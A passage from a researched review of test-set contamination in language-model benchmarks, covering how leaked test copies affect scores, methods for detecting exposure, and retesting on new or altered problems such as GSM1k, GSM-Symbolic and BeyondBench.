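The effect of test material on a score depends partly on how many copies are in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text with between zero and 3,162 added copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores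 fell to about zero.

*Hubble* (2025), a project that trained pairs of models with and without planted text, similarly reports that models began to memorise test questions after a single copy but mostly got no better at other questions from the same benchmark. That looks inconsistent with the MuSR result. A likely reason is that Olmo 3 could already solve many of the mysteries and was then trained on worked solutions, whereas the small models in the MATH experiment could not do competition maths at all, so they had no existing skill for training to improve.

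Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that long training can remove the effect of contamination. They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of a set of multiple-choice questions added 18 points to the score when training ran to twice the Chinchilla length. At 15 times the Chinchilla length, 12 copies had no detectable effect.

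The cause was forgetting. The researchers inserted questions up to 144 times early in training, and the advantage disappeared after five more Chinchilla lengths of fresh text. They saw the same tendency in the larger OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Adding four copies partway through training raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared in the first 13% of the remaining training. Forgetting is not always complete, though. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which questions repeated 144 times still had a significant effect after five Chinchilla lengths.

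Developers commonly train models far past the Chinchilla-optimal length. Meta trained Llama 3 70B for more than ten times that length, so a few copies of test material early in its training may well have had no effect on its scores.

Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, offer a way to reconcile the two sets of results. On their account, how much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and on its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its errors in training compared with learning other things. The incentive depends on the dose, the share of the training data that the test makes up. If R copies of a test with T tokens go into D tokens of training data,

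dose = R · T / D.

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data. In the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, 100 copies would make up about 0.001%, and reaching 2% would take more than 200,000 copies. A larger model has more capacity, so it can memorise the test set even when it makes up a smaller share of the training data. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor predictor of memorisation.

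Besides capacity and dose, the type of answer required probably matters too. Ten copies of MATH, a dose of 0.2%, barely improved the 344-million-parameter model. In a model of nearly the same size, Bordt and colleagues found that four copies of their questions, a dose of at most about 0.03%, raised the score by 11 points. Their questions only required the model to prefer the right option, whereas MATH requires it to write out a whole solution.

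When test material appears in training also matters. Little or no new text follows the last rounds of training, and the datasets for those rounds are small. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's training data, for example, were in a set of only 169,000 prompts.

Measuring the effect of exposure directly requires comparing a model with the same model trained without it. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) built 2,048 small database and Python tasks with four options each. The correct option was arbitrary, so a model could learn it only from training. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, and compared their accuracy on every task. Training on each answer 64 times raised accuracy only 3 to 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and most of the gain remained after rewording.

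Developers could make a similar measurement on their own models. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test questions in the training data at known rates and using the gains on those questions to correct the whole score. The method depends on developers being willing to contaminate a benchmark on purpose and to report it.

### Contamination that later training revives

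A model that seems to have forgotten test questions may still benefit from them later. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion tokens, and also trained a clean version of each model without them. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at first, but their advantage over the clean versions had almost vanished by the end of the 25 billion tokens.

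The researchers then gave each pair post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on data without test questions. They tried supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the good ones. After either method, the contaminated models were ahead again, by more than 2 points in all but one case and by about 4 at most.

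Those gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 3 to 4 points, not counting chance differences between training runs. The pattern across several models is more convincing than any one gap. Still, a developer who checks for contamination only at the end of pretraining could miss it.

The two methods differed in how far the advantage spread. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared GSM8K with GSMPlus, a benchmark made by altering GSM8K's questions, using the difference

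d = (advantage on GSM8K) − (advantage on GSMPlus),

where the advantage is the contaminated model's score minus its clean twin's. After supervised finetuning, the contaminated models were further ahead on the leaked benchmark only, and d grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, they were also ahead on GSMPlus, and d shrank with size and even became negative. The coding results were similar, with an advantage on HumanEval after reinforcement learning but not after supervised finetuning.

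Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turns leaked questions into a more general skill. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for this because its questions closely resemble the leaked ones. HumanEval is a more independent test. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the difference between the methods holds for leading models.

Supervised finetuning does not always revive the effects of contamination. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues finetuned their models on MATH's official training problems. This made the models better at predicting the test solutions if they had seen fewer than ten leaked copies of the test set, but worse if they had seen more than ten, apparently because they forgot solutions they had memorised. Their models had seen the test set from the beginning of pretraining, and in far larger amounts.

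### Practice or artefact?

Two people can accept all these findings and still disagree about whether practice on similar problems makes a score misleading.

One view is that a score indicates how well a model will do on other problems only if the training data did not favour the ones in the test. In the MuSR experiment, Olmo 3 gained more than 20 points from a few hundred stories in the benchmark's style, with no sign of better detective work elsewhere. A rival model with the same reasoning ability but none of those stories would rank far below it, so someone using the scores to choose a model to analyse witness statements would pick the one with more practice at MuSR.

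On the other view, this is learning, because the model solved problems in the other half of MuSR that it had not seen. We would still say that a student who worked through past papers had learned algebra. The definition of an equivalent also counts training text that states a more general problem or supplies the key idea, so a textbook chapter on an algorithm could count as contamination for every exercise that uses it. A corpus without such text would be a poor one for learning to program. And if developers can cover nearly every task that users bring, a model's performance on the rest may matter little in practice.

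Spiesberger and colleagues accept that last point as a valid objection to their work, but say that developers who take this route should disclose it, because people usually interpret a test score on the assumption that training and test data are separate. They also doubt that skill at problems lying between familiar examples will always carry over to problems outside that range. They conclude that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow)", but not illusory.

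Training data can also expose a model to a benchmark's format. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. It reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a puzzle, although the model had received only numbers and had not been told which colours they stood for. The model evidently knew the benchmark's colour code from training, but this does not show that it had seen that particular puzzle.

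Developers often train systems specifically for these puzzles too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest made heavy use of synthetic data and built on a system that kept training during the test. Developers do this openly, and the contest was still hard, with the winner scoring 24.03%.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. Success on unseen mysteries like MuSR's supports the claim that a model can solve such mysteries, whatever its training data contained. Showing that the model reasons well in general also requires evidence of transfer, meaning better performance on problems that need the same skill but do not resemble the benchmark. A useful comparison benchmark must be one on which the model already scores above chance, and the same training data must not contain equivalents of its problems.

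By that standard, the gain from MBPP to HumanEval supports a claim about writing short Python functions. It is little evidence of software engineering ability, since the two benchmarks contain much the same kind of task. It is unclear whether Olmo 3's improvement on MuSR transferred to other detective problems, because TrueDetective was too hard for the model.

Games with unfamiliar rules are a harder test of transfer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models repeatedly mistook the mechanics of new games for those of old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, applying patterns they had learned where they didn't fit. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, was more flexible in at least some games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model devised its own shorthand for the state of a game and used it to plan sequences of moves.

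## Probing a model whose training data are secret

An outsider without access to the training data has to experiment on a model to find out whether it was trained on a benchmark. The most direct method is to check whether the model recites benchmark text, either by giving it the opening words of a question, as Wu and colleagues did, or by asking it about a benchmark's reference solution. Other methods look for subtler evidence in the probabilities the model assigns to words, or in its ability to answer without working through the problem.

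### Unusually predictable text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training on a text raises the probabilities of its tokens, so a text whose tokens have unusually high probabilities may have been in the training data. The simplest test averages the logarithms of the probabilities of all the text's tokens. But formulaic text can have a high average even if the model wasn't trained on it.

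Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely. Most texts contain a few surprising words, and a model that has never seen the text should give them very low probabilities. The test takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, usually 20%, and averages their logarithms. If E is that set of tokens,

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E.

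Suppose a text has ten tokens and E contains two of them. If the model gives those two tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If training on the text has raised those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4. Interpreting either score requires a threshold, which depends on the model and the kind of text. Some variants therefore compare the score with how well the text compresses, or with the score from another model.

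Many of these tests fail when questions are reworded. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried a likelihood tool that compares each question with altered copies and flags a benchmark when at least 85% of its questions look memorised. They ran it on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developer had disclosed training on the practice questions of the MATH benchmark. By the tool's measure, 73% of those questions looked memorised, compared with 19% of the reworded versions.

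### Does an example from the same dataset help?

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step test called CoDeC that uses the model as its own baseline.

1. Measure the average log-probability of an item's tokens when the model sees the item alone.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
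3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ(x), the change in confidence.
4. Repeat for the whole dataset. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset should raise a model's confidence in predicting other examples from that dataset, because it shows their style and vocabulary. Pythia 1.4B, which was not trained on GSM8K, predicted a GSM8K question about boys and girls in a class better when one about tickets to a ball game came first. If a model was trained on the dataset, the added example gives it little new information about style. The model may also have learned to predict each word from the exact words before it, and unfamiliar text in front disrupts that recall. A fall in confidence therefore suggests memorisation. Pythia was trained on physics abstracts, and it predicted one of them worse when another came first.

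Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models, ranging from 410 million to 56 billion parameters, whose training data are public. They compared datasets known to be in the training data with datasets published later. CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%, meaning a training dataset almost always scored higher than an unseen one. Min-K% reached 78.5%, and the plain average of log-probabilities reached 75.7%.

That comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The training datasets were mostly parts of large collections, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, recent books and news, so the groups differed in more than exposure. A finetuning experiment addresses much of this concern. Four models were finetuned on datasets they had or had not seen before, and their scores on those datasets rose above 90% every time. But finetuning on one dataset gives a model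 far more exposure to it than a few copies of a benchmark among trillions of tokens would. In a more realistic test, on yearly maths competitions, six models had median scores only 5 to 15 points higher for the years before their training cutoffs than for later ones.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning and one between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. They also advise comparing several models on the same dataset, because a very varied dataset can score up to 60% even if the model has never seen it. Training on closely related data can also raise the score, so a high score does not prove that the test itself leaked. After finetuning on part of MMLU, for example, Pythia scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen.

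In the CoDeC paper's best real-world case, the method gave Qwen 2.5 a contamination score of 100% on GSM8K's practice questions and 27% on its test questions. This fits the developer's disclosure that it trained on the practice questions after removing those that closely overlapped with the test. If familiarity with the dataset's style were enough to produce a high score, the test questions should have scored high too. CoDeC seems to respond to both exact text and general style, in proportions that vary from case to case.

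It can also give misleadingly high or low scores. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its heavy training for conversation made it tend to end the text and start a reply. Changing the layout of questions lowers the score even for training data, and the largest models tend to score low. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, stayed below 20% on every benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorisation regardless of what their training data contained. If so, a low score is weak evidence that a large model did not see the benchmark in training.

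Even so, CoDeC helps identify a model that stands out from its peers, and researchers have begun to run it on their own tests. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks used to evaluate a new reasoning procedure, because a model that recalls the answers would confound the procedure's measured effect.

### Forcing an answer without reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer a hard question. This can hide memorisation, because a model that reasons well gets both familiar and new questions right. Lan and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning out. Their Zero-CoT Probe works like this:

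1. Write a twin of each question with the same logic, a new setting and new numbers of similar size. Six books in a 12-inch stack, at 80 pages to the inch, have 160 pages each. In the twin, five notebooks in a 15-inch stack, at 90 pages to the inch, have 270.
2. Make the model answer immediately. With an open model, the tester starts the reply with words such as "The final answer is". With a closed one, the tester can only instruct it to give nothing but the answer.
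3. Compare accuracy on the originals and the twins. If the tester can see token probabilities, compare the probability of the correct answer as well.
4. Test whether the originals do better by more than chance would explain.

Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic in one step, so a correct answer without reasoning doesn't show that the model had stored it. The twins measure that ability. On GSM8K's practice questions, Qwen2.5-Math got 45.8% of the originals right without reasoning, 42.0% of reworded versions with the same numbers, and 33.4% of the twins. With reasoning, the gap disappeared: it got 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the twins.

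The probe flagged all six combinations of model and dataset in which the model had trained on the questions or rewordings of them. The models were Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, with 7 billion parameters each, and Qwen3-8B. The probe flagged none of the four clean combinations. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate. A probe that wrongly flagged clean combinations half the time would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

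The probe detects stored answers, so it might miss soft contamination of the kind that taught Olmo 3 to solve MuSR's mysteries. Training on equivalent questions with different numbers would help a model about as much with the twins as with the originals, and so might leave no gap between the two scores.

Lan and colleagues also tried the probe on commercial models. Without reasoning, GPT-4o correctly answered 38.0% of the questions from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and 32.9% of the twins. For GPT-5.1, the gap was only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. They suggest that its developer filtered the training data more aggressively, but a model that was trained on the questions and didn't retain the answers would give the same result. They also expect closed models to become harder to probe, because instructing them not to reason may stop working.

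### How the evidence disappears

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests ten detection methods on models that the researchers contaminated with half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks. A method succeeds if it gives the leaked questions higher scores than the other half. The study considers two points at which a leak might occur.

In one scenario, benchmark questions leak into the data used to teach an ordinary model to reason. The researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each leaked question, with solutions written by a stronger model. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks reached 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean finetuning. They then trained the contaminated model on clean questions using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers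 to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

In the other scenario, four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters are finetuned on the leaked questions with worked reasoning as their final training step. The table gives the average AUC in percent for four of the detection methods; random guessing would give 50. LiRA divides the model's average log-probability by that of a reference model.

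| Method | Early leak, before GRPO | After 64 steps | After 156 steps | Late leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 75.5 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 58.3 |
| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 | 50.9 | 58.1 |
| Max-K% (most likely tokens) | 69.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| LiRA | 89.1 | 80.1 | 71.8 | 60.4 |

Even before GRPO, only five of the ten methods did much better than guessing. They were tested on the model's own answers, because outsiders don't have the solutions it trained on. Min-K% scored 49.0% when applied to the text of the questions, and would have missed the leak even before GRPO.

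After 156 steps of GRPO, a short run by the standards of leading developers, the methods that use no reference model did no better than chance. LiRA still partly worked on this model, but fell to 54.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell less on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where Min-K% went from 79.0% to 69.4% after 64 steps.

The model had not forgotten the questions, since its accuracy after GRPO was still about 7 points above that of the clean finetuned model. A clean model that also had GRPO is a fairer comparison. It scored 40.5%, which leaves an advantage of 4 to 5 points. Four further passes of ordinary finetuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

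The study traces the effect to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Clipping stops an answer from influencing training further once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the model wrote it. After GRPO, the average log-probability test scored 61.3% with clipping and 73.3% without it; the second figure is close to its score before GRPO. A simpler method that keeps only correct answers and finetunes on them did not hide the leak, but adding clipping and the related weighting to it did.

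According to the study's mathematical account, the probabilities a model assigns to correct answers vary more for unseen questions than for leaked ones. Clipping limits the influence of unusual correct answers, so training mostly reinforces typical ones. The model's confidence has more room to rise on unseen questions, and the two sets of questions become more alike. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions, but the effect also appeared with clean questions, so the experiments with and without clipping are stronger evidence than the proof.

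The late leak was hard to detect for a different reason. Confidence rose by a similar amount on leaked and unseen questions, apparently because what the models learned from the worked reasoning applied to both. Olmo 3's accuracy also rose by a similar amount on the two halves of MuSR. Any method that compares the halves is unlikely to work well there, even though the whole benchmark has become easier for the model. Detection worked better on questions that need less reasoning. The average log-probability test reached 75.8% for one model on subjects such as law and history in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

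Some of the individual results are noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each. The study also did not test CoDeC or the Zero-CoT Probe. Lan and colleagues included a stage of GRPO when they contaminated their own models, and their probe still detected the contamination. That is encouraging, but they used different models and data, so it doesn't show that the probe would have succeeded where the others failed.

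### What a flag is worth

Suppose a probe flags 80% of the questions that a model has seen and 10% of those it hasn't. These rates are made up, and better than those in the table above. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, the probe flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of its 114 flags, or 14%, are correct.

With h for the share of exposed questions that the probe flags, f for the share of clean ones, and e, as before, for the share exposed, the chance that a flagged question was exposed is

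h·e / (h·e + f·(1 − e)).

If 300 of the 1,000 questions had leaked, the same probe would flag 240 of them and 70 clean ones, so 77% of its flags would be right. The share of questions flagged is also a poor estimate of the share exposed. When only 2% of the questions have leaked, as in the first case, the probe flags 11.4% of the benchmark. Someone who knew h and f could correct for this, but nobody knows them for a model with secret training data and an unknown history of reinforcement learning.

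Suppose later training has cut h to 10%, the same as f. With 300 leaked questions, flagged and unflagged questions each have a 30% chance of having leaked. The probe can no longer distinguish leaked questions from clean ones, but its output would look like that of a working probe on a nearly clean benchmark.

The same reasoning applies to verdicts on whole benchmarks. Lan and colleagues convert the p-value from their comparison into a "Contamination Confidence", C = B / (B + 1), where B = 1 / (−e·p·ln p) for p below about 0.37 and e ≈ 2.718. B is an upper limit on how strongly the data can favour contamination, and the formula for C assumes that contamination was 50% likely before the test. For GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, C is 0.855, which they call definitive. If contamination was only 10% likely before the test, the same result would make it at most about 40% likely.

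### Exposure and inflation

A positive result from a probe with a low false-alarm rate is evidence of exposure, though often to related material rather than the test itself. The evidence is stronger if other models score low on the same dataset and if a different kind of method gives the same result. A negative result is only weak evidence that the model was not exposed, especially if the model is large or was trained with reinforcement learning, as is now true of most leading models.

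Neither result shows how much of a score comes from exposure. Qwen2.5-Math certainly trained on GSM8K's practice questions, and the Zero-CoT Probe detects this easily, but when it reasoned, the model did just as well on the twins as on the originals. The contaminated model in the fragility study kept an advantage of 4 to 5 points after most of the evidence of contamination had disappeared. Someone relying on the probes alone would have distrusted Qwen2.5-Math's score and accepted the contaminated model's.

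Developers could remove much of this guesswork by naming the benchmark material they trained on and describing how they filtered it, as Qwen's developer did for GSM8K. They could also search their own data for each test question and publish the matches, with separate scores for matched and unmatched questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* also calls for them to release intermediate versions of their models, which would let outsiders look for a leak before reinforcement learning hides it. Access to token probabilities would help with closed models too. One of Lan and colleagues' tests needed 50 to 100 questions to give a clear result with those probabilities, compared with 200 to 500 using accuracy alone.

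## Retesting on new and altered problems

An evaluator can measure how much exposure has inflated a score by giving the model a second test that it can't have seen and comparing the two results. The second test estimates a_n, the accuracy on new items in the formula from the first section, even if the evaluator doesn't know how many items leaked. This method doesn't require access to the training data or depend on traces of memorisation that later training may have erased.

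The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two tests match. Scores also fall when the new problems are harder, when their format is confusing, or by chance.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model scores 80% on an old set of 500 problems and 75% on a new set of 500. For two sets of different problems, with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

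1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.00032 + 0.000375), or about 5.2 points. The true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 10 points, so the 5-point gap alone is not enough to establish a real difference. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

Matching each new problem to an old one makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs with different outcomes affect the gap. Suppose that in 500 pairs the model solves only the original in 40 cases and only the new problem in 15. The scores can still be 80% and 75%, but the margin of error on the 5-point gap falls to about 2.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

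### Writing a new test

The most careful way to get unseen problems is to pay people to write them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built GSM1k this way. The team had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. After these checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts remained.

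Zhang and colleagues checked whether GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, trained only on data from before GSM8K was published, did about equally well on both sets. None of these checks is very sensitive. Fourteen people are too few to reveal a modest difference in difficulty, and the two models were so weak at maths that they could hardly have revealed one either.

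The results for stronger models are better evidence that the two sets are similar in difficulty. Most of the leading models of the time scored about the same on both, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. If the new problems had been much harder, those models should have lost points too.

Some models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, by up to 8%. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, which is more convincing than a drop in any one of them. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more accuracy, which is consistent with partial memorisation, though this accounted for only about a third of the variation in rank (r² = 0.36).

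Even the models with the largest gaps could do grade-school maths. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developer filtered the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model solves new problems just as well whether or not it has seen the old ones.

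A new test stays new only while its questions are secret. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. They also had to send the questions to companies' servers to test commercial models. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions for errors.

### Using problems from after the cutoff

It takes less work to divide existing problems by date and compare a model's accuracy on those published before and after its training cutoff. Maths competitions provide new problems every year, and live hacking contests do the same for security skills. These problems were also written for purposes other than testing AI.

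The samples are often small. If each year's paper has 30 problems and a model scores 80% on one and 75% on the next, the margin of error on the difference is 21 points. The new problems also stop being a reliable test once developers train on them. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues argue in *BeyondBench* (2025) that even fresh olympiad questions are likely to be contaminated, and that their supply is limited. A new competition problem may also be similar enough to an old one that training on the old one helps.

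Difficulty is a bigger problem here than with GSM1k, since nobody adjusted the new paper to match the old one. Human results can help. If R is the average score of human contestants, the part of the model's drop that difficulty doesn't explain is roughly

(A_old − A_new) − (R_old − R_new),

where A is the model's accuracy. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 70% while the contestants' average falls from 50% to 44%. Difficulty then accounts for about 6 of the 10 points, and 4 remain. This assumes that whatever made the paper harder for people made it harder for the model to the same degree. It may not have, and the contestants may also have been a stronger group in one year than in the other.

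An older model can serve as the reference instead if its training cutoff predates both sets. It has to be good enough to solve a fair share of the problems, which GPT-2 was not. Ideally, it would score about as well on the old set as the newer model would have without exposure. In fast-moving areas, such a model rarely exists.

### Changing names and numbers

Templates control difficulty better because the structure of each problem stays the same. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the 5,000 new questions. They also made GSM-NoOp, a set in which each question contains an extra clause that should not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

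| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that language models of the time imitated solution steps from their training data and were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

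The first difficulty with this is that there were only 100 original questions, so a score of 85% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points, however many new versions the other set contains. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have the same GSM-Symbolic scores in the original table as their chat-trained versions, despite different scores on GSM8K, so someone probably copied the entries by mistake. Across models, the reanalysis found weak evidence of a general decline. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point, but accepted that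 their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

The new questions were also harder. One template is based on a question about 62 toys but draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with a range that includes the original ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

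Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. They compared each question with its own variants, and treated the 5,000 variants as versions of 100 problems rather than as 5,000 independent problems. Eight models showed a significant change. The new questions had larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

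Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples that came before each question. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had interpreted the questions correctly but made arithmetic errors. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. With so few original questions, a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out an inflated score.

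### When a drop has nothing to do with memory

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

This drop can't be evidence of contamination. GSM-NoOp adds its clauses to questions that already have new names and numbers, so the models had seen neither version. GPT-4o's score didn't fall when the numbers changed, but it fell 32 points when the clause was added. At most, this result shows brittleness, meaning that a small change to the input disrupts a skill the model otherwise has. Brittleness still counts against a claim of general capability, but it doesn't imply that exposure inflated the original score.

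The drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp may reflect ambiguous questions rather than brittle models. People normally mention a fact in a question because it matters, so a solver told that some kiwis are small could reasonably leave them out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so a language model wrote new clauses for 945 questions. With all the clauses included, the post reports nearly the same drop as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that might plausibly affect the answer, which left 117. On those, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, within the margin of error.

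The filter was strict, and a second model judging the same clauses would have kept about three times as many. The filter may have removed the clauses that were hardest to ignore along with the unfair ones. But the drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the second model's larger selection. Since GPT-4o also did well on the clauses that passed the filter, its 2024 result was probably due largely to ambiguous questions. In any case, the original conclusion about reasoning does not describe 2026 models well.

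### Generating endless problems

A program that generates a fresh problem for every test avoids the need to keep anything secret. RandomCalculation, which features in the next case study, does this for arithmetic. BeyondBench, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 44 kinds of task, from adding up lists to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It works as follows:

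1. Choose the size of the problem and a random seed, and generate an instance.
2. Compute every valid answer with a conventional algorithm. Skip the instance if there is none.
3. Give it to the model, and accept any of the valid answers.

The program also shrinks a problem if the solution would be too long for the model to write out. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, according to Srivastava and colleagues. If the training data contained 10¹² of them, the chance that a newly generated instance was among them would be at most one in a thousand.

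The evaluation covered 101 models. On the ten hardest tasks, GPT-5 scored 71.7% with tools such as code execution and 50.3% without them. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.4% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 27.2%. Without tools, GPT-5's average over all three difficulty levels fell from 83.6% to 66.8%, below GPT-OSS-120B's 76.0%. Whether tool use should count depends on the claim being made, since a model that writes a program to solve a Sudoku can solve Sudokus in practice.

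Srivastava and colleagues also note that models scoring over 90% on benchmarks like GSM8K get only about 50% on BeyondBench's "equivalent" tasks, and conclude that the older scores overestimate reasoning. This doesn't follow, because tasks like Sudoku differ from grade-school word problems in subject and difficulty as well as in whether models saw them in training. BeyondBench measures how well models do its tasks, but there is no older version of the same tasks to compare against, so it can't show that earlier scores were inflated.

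Accuracy on some of these tasks drops sharply as they get larger, but this doesn't show that the model never had the skill, because a longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves) and only 8% of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves).

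A generator protects against exact copies of test problems in the training data, but a model can still be trained on similar problems. When Srivastava and colleagues finetuned five models on 66,000 generated problems and tested them on new ones, scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones. They regard learning a general method this way as genuine learning. As with MuSR's generated mysteries, whether it counts as genuine depends on how broad a skill the score is supposed to measure. The generator's code is public, so a developer could produce unlimited training problems.

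### Changing the right answer

Most exam questions have no numbers to swap. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice. The old answer is no longer listed, so a model that memorized it has to reject every other option instead.

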